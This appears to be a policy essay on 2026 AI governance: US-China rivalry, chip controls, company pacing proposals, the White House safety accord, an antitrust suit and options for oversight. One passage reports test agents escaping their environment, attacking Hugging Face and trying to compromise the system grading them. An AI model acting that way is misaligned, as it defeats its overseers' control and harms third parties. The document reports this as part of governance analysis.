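After the September summit, Trump told reporters why he would not share more with China: "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other." He put the American lead at one to two years and said China wanted to stop American progress. Finke had estimated the lead at around seven months.

The reasoning makes sense for a leader that expects to win. With the values Aarne and Petrie suggest for their model, a state gains from an agreement only if its chance of winning is below 74 percent. Trump evidently thinks American chances are better than that, or that the risk is smaller than they assume.

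As a policy toward rivals, however, it rules out opening up while ahead, the only time when doing so would show restraint. A leader that opens its laboratories gives up something valuable, so outsiders have reason to believe the gesture, whereas a country that opens up only after losing its lead may be trying to slow its competitor. Trump also said in November that "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times. A Chinese official who took him at his word would conclude that the United States meant to dominate and that promises made during the race would not outlast it.

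Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would be large enough to change this. On a trip to Washington, she heard several people say that the United States should get further ahead so that it would have room to slow down. When she asked how far ahead was enough, nobody had a clear answer. She thinks Americans overrate China's position because they mistake its ambitions and resources for capabilities. If she is right, a measured lead of two years might not reassure Washington any more than a lead of seven months.

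Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, thinks China's condition for cooperating is an equal seat in setting standards. The article followed the Chinese Foreign Ministry's rebuke of an American executive's essay on pacing AI. Cui Fan, an economist quoted by Global Times, believes Washington wants the two countries to manage risks together while the US keeps its technological advantage. A communication channel is compatible with both positions because it leaves the technological gap as it is and requires neither country to slow down. Limits on training would force the two governments to decide whether that gap should close.

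The same issue arose with nuclear weapons when Trump, Xi and Putin issued a declaration in Shenzhen promising dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Global Times commented that trilateral arms talks would be neither fair nor realistic at this stage, because China's arsenal is much smaller than those of the other two countries. Beijing could make the same objection to an AI limit that locked in its current disadvantage in computing power.

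### What outsiders did, and why

The clearest change in behaviour is in China's chip purchases. Bessent said that Chinese companies had placed few orders for the H200, even though licences were available, because they were trying to build their own supply of chips. He thought they were probably many years behind. Trump said that if the United States did not sell chips to China, China would make them itself.

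American controls have probably sped up this effort, but they did not start it. Singer and colleagues describe self-sufficiency in AI as an established Chinese goal, which the government continued to pursue in 2025. The lack of interest in the H200 shows how hard it is to undo the effects of exclusion. A buyer that expects its supply to be cut off after a scandal or a change of administration has reason to pay more for a worse domestic chip. Offering better chips would not remove that fear unless the United States could also make the offer hard to withdraw.

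CBS News attributes China's restrictions on rare earths, minerals that its rivals need for advanced manufacturing, to the US tariffs of 2025, which explain them more easily than AI clubs do. The restrictions may still affect the next round of talks, since Korea JoongAng Daily expected the Shenzhen talks to center on trading Chinese rare earths for American AI technology. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the chip rule of November 2026. The summit still went ahead three days later, so the new penalty did not end the safety talks.

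China has also adopted stricter safety measures at home for reasons other than foreign pressure. Sacks, in *ما لم يفهمه الغرب عن سلامة الذكاء الاصطناعي في الصين* ("What the West has not understood about AI safety in China"), explains that Chinese regulators often respond to domestic events. Protests by taxi drivers in Wuhan drew the leadership's attention to driverless cars. New rules on companion chatbots, which address the risk of users harming themselves, led some companies to remove their AI agents from app stores. A September 2026 report linked to the country's internet regulator covered attacks on infrastructure and catastrophic loss of control, and called for testing before release.

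These measures benefit other countries because they reduce the danger of an accident in China without requiring an agreement. They also weaken the case for treating exclusion as harmless or as useful pressure. China adopted them while outside both the institute network and Pax Silica, but nothing suggests that it would have done less as a member. Through the network, Chinese researchers could have gained better testing methods, and other members could have seen more closely how China's rules work in practice.

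Pax Silica grew from six signatories to more than twenty in about eight months, which suggests that many middle powers would rather join an American group with vague benefits than stay outside it. Some probably joined for investment, and others to avoid future chip controls, since the Diffusion Framework had shown how suddenly Washington could put a country in a lower tier. But the framework was gone by the time they joined, and the United States was negotiating tariffs and defence with many of them, so their signatures are weak evidence that fear of exclusion alone brought them in.

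## Safety agreements among AI companies in 2026

In 2026 several American AI companies called for slower development, and six of them signed a safety accord at the White House. Little of this was agreement in the strict sense, because companies made the most specific promises individually and their executives endorsed much of the rest in social media posts.

### From a staff statement to a White House accord

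In July, senior staff at several major laboratories signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), they said competitive pressure was too strong for any one company to slow down alone. They asked governments to support a global effort to slow automated AI development. The signatories were employees, so the statement did not commit their companies to anything.

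The same month, OpenAI lost control of AI agents it was testing. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, about 1,200 of them escaped their test environment and hundreds attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to compromise the system grading them.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited this incident on 12 September when he called for slower progress. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His other reason was recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build more capable AI, which he said had sped up progress since the summer. He did not ask for a halt. He proposed three steps:

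1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, and OpenAI's Sam Altman said the same day that his company would too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (also called xAI) and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expressed support. None of the four companies announced a jointly agreed limit on progress.

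Amodei also wanted the companies to start setting standards together while legislators worked on a law. He had written in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move very slowly. The idea of joint standards reappeared in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Donald Trump, who had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax two weeks earlier, signed the accord on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI.

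The accord has four layers, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. Each company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, and an internal team checks that the monitoring works. The company works with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors oversees the whole system. The companies will meet to establish standards and best practices.

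The accord is voluntary and adds no regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It names no common auditor or single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may advance, so a signatory could keep every promise while training its next model as fast as it can. The planned meetings could grow into an industry standards body, but the layers don't cover who else may attend or how the companies would settle disagreements.

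| | What companies committed to | What people only endorsed |
|---|---|---|
| Staff statement, July | Nothing | A global effort to slow automated AI development |
| Amodei's essay, 12 September | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI | Slower progress across the industry |
| White House accord, 29 September | Controls, outside audits, board oversight and meetings on standards at six companies | The possibility of turning these steps into law |

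### What has happened since

Outside evaluators had begun work at Anthropic by 30 November, when Amodei reviewed progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It had paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). When a new Anthropic model advances the frontier, there is now a 14-day wait before anyone may use it for research on later models, except safety research.

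Anthropic took these steps on its own and can reverse them without another company's consent. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* ("Amodei calls for laws to slow frontier AI") reports that Amodei described them as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Google, whose AI chief had endorsed the September essay, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

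The evaluators may also have less access than the companies promised. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the commentator thezvi praised both companies for giving evaluators access but thought it was less than an employee has, because companies have intellectual property to protect.

Amodei now wants Congress to make such measures compulsory. Frontier companies would have to assess risks when they begin training a model or using it internally, submit to outside tests and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Regulators could block models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for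 AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*.

### Who was outside

Chinese laboratories had no part in the accord, and Amodei's plan would bring them in only at the third step, through their government. They may not want to slow down in the meantime. A September discussion on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* described two of them, Zhipu and Moonshot, as still producing models.

Mistral, the leading French developer, is based in a democracy, so the essay's second step could include it if the others counted it as a frontier company. But all six companies that signed the White House accord are American. Mistral's customers could come to expect it to meet standards that those six drew up at their meetings without its input.

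Smaller companies were also outsiders. Amodei's proposed law would exempt them, which spares them the cost but also leaves them out of the talks on rules they would face if they grew. Some developers of openly released models are large companies that could attend the meetings, while others are universities or volunteers with nobody to send.

Any of these outsiders could adopt the accord's four layers without joining, since a company carries out each layer internally or with an auditor it hires. Kazakhstan similarly adopted the Australia Group's export rules without joining the group. But the accord offers no benefits to outside companies that comply, and no way for others to recognise their compliance.

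### The American lead

Amodei's argument for slowing down depends on a lead over China. He wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". He considers it reckless to build AI too fast, but thinks not building it would leave it to authoritarian powers. In his second essay, he asks Washington to pursue safety coordination with Beijing while "holding the line on export controls".

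He therefore wants to slow the members of his plan while holding back the main outsider. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the measures he backs: limits on selling China advanced chips and the equipment to make them, stronger protection against the theft of models, and action against unauthorised distillation. Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so a laboratory can copy some of a rival's abilities without stealing its weights. In May Anthropic had argued for similar policies to give democracies a commanding lead by 2028.

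The earlier worked example shows a good reason for a measure of this kind. When only members slowed down, racing became so attractive to the outsider that no promise could persuade it to hold back. The size of the lead also limits how long members can wait. Amodei says that American laboratories are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company had waited six weeks, as Anthropic did, while Chinese companies carried on, they would have used up 12 to 23 percent of that lead. Because only Anthropic waited, the United States probably lost much less of its lead.

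*Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in The New Indian Express, summarises the plan for China as four levels of coordination, from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to a full pause. The article tests the plan against a model of a two-player race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The model's four variables are the gap in capability, the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control and uncertainty about whether there is a prize to win. Depending on these variables, the two sides may both pause, both race, or both prefer to pause but fear that the other will cheat. In a fourth case, which the researchers call Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower races to catch up.

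The article places Amodei's plan in this fourth case. In the model, Subversion ends when the follower comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when its chip supply is cut. In the earlier worked example, with the members slowing down, the outsider had a 35 percent chance of winning a prize worth 2 and put the risk of catastrophe from racing at 20 percent, which made racing worth 0.56. If it came to believe that the risk was 50 percent, racing would be worth only 0.5 × 0.35 × 2 = 0.35, and it would hold back if it thought the members were more than 65 percent likely to keep their promises. Cutting off chips could also work in that example, but it worked far better when aimed only at an outsider that raced than when applied to every outsider. The measures on Amodei's list would apply to Chinese companies whether or not they were racing.

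Evidence about accidents might therefore achieve more than another round of chip controls. The New Indian Express reports that the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The United States would lose little by sharing a detailed account of how OpenAI's agents escaped, and it might persuade Chinese officials that the same could happen in their own laboratories.

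Others doubt that the American lead is worth so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities the lead has to cover, by how much and for how long. He also asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances, he sees no reason to assume that Americans would still control it.

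### "A club whose membership rules have been drafted"

China Daily, a state newspaper, called the proposal a "club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The newspaper added that a global framework without China was "not quite global". Global Times, another state newspaper, described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's AI development and shut the country out of AI governance, Alberto reports.

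The complaint has some force. Under Amodei's plan, companies in democracies would agree on standards and limits before China was likely to have any say, although he says the steps need not happen in strict order. If China joined later, it would have to accept or renegotiate rules that others had written. The third step leaves room for China, so the essay doesn't propose excluding it permanently. But the essay gives no terms of entry, and the export controls would stay in place while the two sides talked.

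China Daily has an interest in making this criticism, since equal membership would help China whether or not it made AI safer. Its account of the order of events is still accurate. Intelsat also began with a small group that set the terms, but its founders promised in the first agreement to renegotiate them with everyone who had joined. Amodei's plan could include a similar promise about its standards and limits.

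The Anthropic CEO's choice of words may also make entry harder. In *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, a reader's letter to The Straits Times, Falcucci wrote that it was unrealistic to expect China to negotiate after an essay had called it a "grave danger", and suggested starting from vulnerabilities that both sides recognise. He cited a study in which negative descriptions of an adversary made people more resistant to cooperating with it against common threats, though he admitted that the study covered the public and not political leaders.

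### How safety rules can hurt rivals

An agreement can damage a competitor without naming it, for example through the choice of thresholds. Holland & Knight gives the example of a checkpoint where a model that can exploit software flaws at a certain success rate must pass alignment tests before further development. If established companies set that rate just above what their existing models can do, the first company to face the tests may be a challenger. They could also design the tests around methods they have already developed.

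Amodei's two main limits would affect challengers differently. One is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days for models that go well beyond existing ones. A company in second place could catch up while the leader waits, because its own model would not be far enough ahead of those already in use to trigger the waiting period. The other limit, which blocks capable models that lack matching safety work, is more likely to protect the leaders, since they have the largest safety teams. Both limits require measuring how capable a model is. Nathan Lambert, a guest on ModelTalk, argued that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to a pause.

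Compliance is another source of harm because much of its cost does not depend on a company's size. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. That annual cost would be 0.5% of revenue for a hypothetical company with annual revenue of $40 billion, but 50% for one with $400 million. A smaller developer would presumably need fewer evaluators, but each would still have to learn how its systems work.

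Amodei's exemption for smaller companies removes much of this burden, but a company that outgrew the exemption would face risk assessments, outside testing and permanent evaluators all at once. Investors might hesitate to fund the model that took it over the threshold. Legislators could phase in the duties over two or three generations of models, or charge for evaluation in proportion to revenue.

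Open developers may be unable to comply with some safety rules, however much they spend. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and switch the model off, but a developer can do neither once it has published the weights. A rule that required continuous monitoring of users would therefore ban open release in effect. There may be sound safety reasons to ban open release of the most dangerous models, but companies that sell closed models would gain from such a ban, since open models may be their greatest long-term competition, according to The American Conservative. Those companies should not be the ones to decide which models the ban covers.

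### Project Glasswing

Access to a restricted model can be the most direct advantage of being an insider. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which let selected organisations, including Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, search for flaws in important software with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public. Anthropic held the model back because attackers could use it to break into systems, and it wanted defenders to find and repair flaws before comparable models became widely available.

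Anthropic chose the participants, so outside companies had no vote and no right to join, but they could still benefit from the repairs. In an invented example, an outside country's banks depend on software with 1,000 serious undiscovered flaws. Of these, 800 are in operating systems and browsers that the participants also use, and 200 are in domestic software. If the participants repair 90 percent of the shared flaws, the banks have 280 left and are much safer from ordinary criminals.

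Outsiders are not safer from anyone who has the model. A government that obtained access could use it to find perhaps 180 of the 200 flaws in an outsider's domestic software, and the outsider would have no comparable tool to find them first. This is the security dilemma Jervis described in his account of the British navy, with a model in place of the fleet. A published repair can also show attackers where the flaw was, so outsiders that update slowly may be worse off for a while.

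The case for restricting the model is strong, because a general release would have given it to criminals at the same time as defenders. Anthropic could reassure outsiders without giving them the model by committing to a deadline for reporting every software flaw to its maintainers, including Chinese and Russian ones. It could also let foreign banks and hospitals submit their software for inspection, although few governments would hand such code to an American company. By June Anthropic had announced access for institutions in fifteen partner countries, which reduced the number of outsiders but did nothing for those it distrusted.

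### The antitrust suit

American law also restricts what competitors may agree to. On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), they claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow development and so made subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying users across the country.

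The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down on its own for safety, and that companies may ask Congress for regulation or an exemption. They object to companies slowing down together, which they call a shortcut that replaces individual accountability with collective restraint. They date most of the alleged coordination to 12 September, when the heads of all four companies publicly backed slower development, and cite the July statement as evidence that talks had begun earlier. ETV Bharat attributes that statement to senior staff, while Tom's Hardware writes that the laboratories signed it. The difference could matter in court, because a statement that employees sign as individuals is weaker evidence of an agreement between their employers.

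The case is still at an early stage. *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports that a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the other defendants. The ruling did not decide whether the defendants had agreed to anything.

To win, the plaintiffs will have to show that the companies made an agreement, since rivals may lawfully come to the same view or copy each other's decisions. The public record helps the defendants. Anthropic announced its delay as its own decision, and Google's four releases in about a month are hard to reconcile with a pact to slow down. Private messages between the companies could still provide evidence of an agreement.

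### What the law already protects

The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight explains that courts use two tests. Under the rule of reason, a judge weighs an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. Under the per se rule, the court condemns an agreement without considering its effects. Agreements that are illegal per se include price fixing and "naked" agreements to restrict output, whose only purpose is to limit production.

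A promise by competitors to develop AI more slowly could look like a restriction of output. If a court classified it as a naked restriction, the firm thinks a safety justification would be unlikely to save it. Companies run much less antitrust risk if they invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables than if they agree on a common timetable. Embedded evaluators require no coordination between competitors.

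The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers partial antitrust protection. It requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it limits the damages they face if they have notified the government. The Act could cover a shared laboratory for testing models, but probably not a pacing agreement, because its definition of a joint venture generally excludes agreements that restrict the participants' other research.

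### For and against a waiver

Amodei wrote in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination would need government support, and a footnote mentioned mediation or waivers of the antitrust rules. The argument for a waiver follows from the July statement. If each company would slow down only when its rivals did, a law that forbids them to agree prevents any of them from slowing down. A waiver could also come into force sooner than a full system of regulation.

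Opponents distrust the people asking for an exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but notes that Anthropic was ahead and preparing to go public when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. A leading company loses less from a general slowdown than one that still has to catch up. Even Altman said that companies did not have to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

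Altman is right about evaluators, audits and each company's own delays, but his point doesn't extend to a joint limit on training or self-improvement, which carries the greatest legal risk. A law that imposed the limit on every frontier company would remove the need for an agreement between them, and so for a waiver. It would also bind companies that refused to cooperate. Amodei himself calls regulation the most effective method. The waiver would mainly cover the period before such a law exists, and it should expire when the law takes effect, or after a year or two if Congress hasn't passed one.

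The waiver's scope matters more to outsiders than its existence. It could let companies agree on limits for themselves while leaving any joint action against non-members illegal. Members could then agree to a 90-day wait, but not to refuse cloud computing to a start-up that had not joined. American law would still protect Mistral and other foreign companies from a boycott, as would European competition law, which a waiver from Washington would not suspend.

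### Which rules would answer the objections

The signatories could address China Daily's complaint about who was invited, at least for companies, by admitting to their meetings any developer that adopts the four layers and has an outside auditor confirm it. Mistral could qualify quickly, and smaller companies could send a joint representative. Chinese companies might also qualify, but American officials would worry about what those companies learned at the meetings, and Beijing might forbid them to let foreign evaluators in. The signatories could keep sensitive findings about particular models out of the shared sessions, much as Adan and colleagues proposed different levels of access for the network of safety institutes.

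Published criteria would help even companies that did not join. If the members stated in advance what level of capability triggered a duty, and explained why, a challenger could plan for it and a regulator could check whether the threshold was just above the incumbents' own models. The members would have to revise the threshold often, so they should publish each proposed change and answer objections from non-members before adopting it.

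The independence of evaluators depends largely on who chooses and pays them. Anthropic pays Accenture, which gives Accenture a reason to please its client. The American Conservative also alleges personal and financial ties between Anthropic and METR, the nonprofit that Amodei named as a possible evaluator, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies. Banking, the precedent Amodei cites, has a better arrangement, in which government supervisors examine banks whether or not the banks approve of them, and fees set by the authorities pay for much of the work. An AI regulator could collect a levy in proportion to revenue, assign the evaluators itself and rotate them between companies. Outsiders would benefit more if the evaluators could publish a short finding on whether each company had kept its commitments.

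Government supervision would answer the objection that an industry should not police itself, and would give a waiver some accountability, but it would also create a new danger. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video software company, calls the regulator the plan's single point of failure because nothing in the plan ensures that officials with the power to stop AI systems will use it well. Court review of decisions to block a model would offer some protection, as would requiring the agency to give its reasons.

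Supervision from Washington would make the problem worse for China, because Chinese companies would hardly believe that a regulator that also enforced chip controls was judging only their safety. The Toda Peace Institute therefore recommends giving the power to certify and restrict the most dangerous systems to a body seen as legitimate beyond any one coalition, with roles for the United Nations, regional organisations and independent assessors. Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to accept such a body soon. As a smaller first step, evaluators from a few countries that both governments trust, perhaps including Singapore, could check whether American and Chinese laboratories keep the same narrow commitment, such as the 14-day wait that Anthropic already observes.
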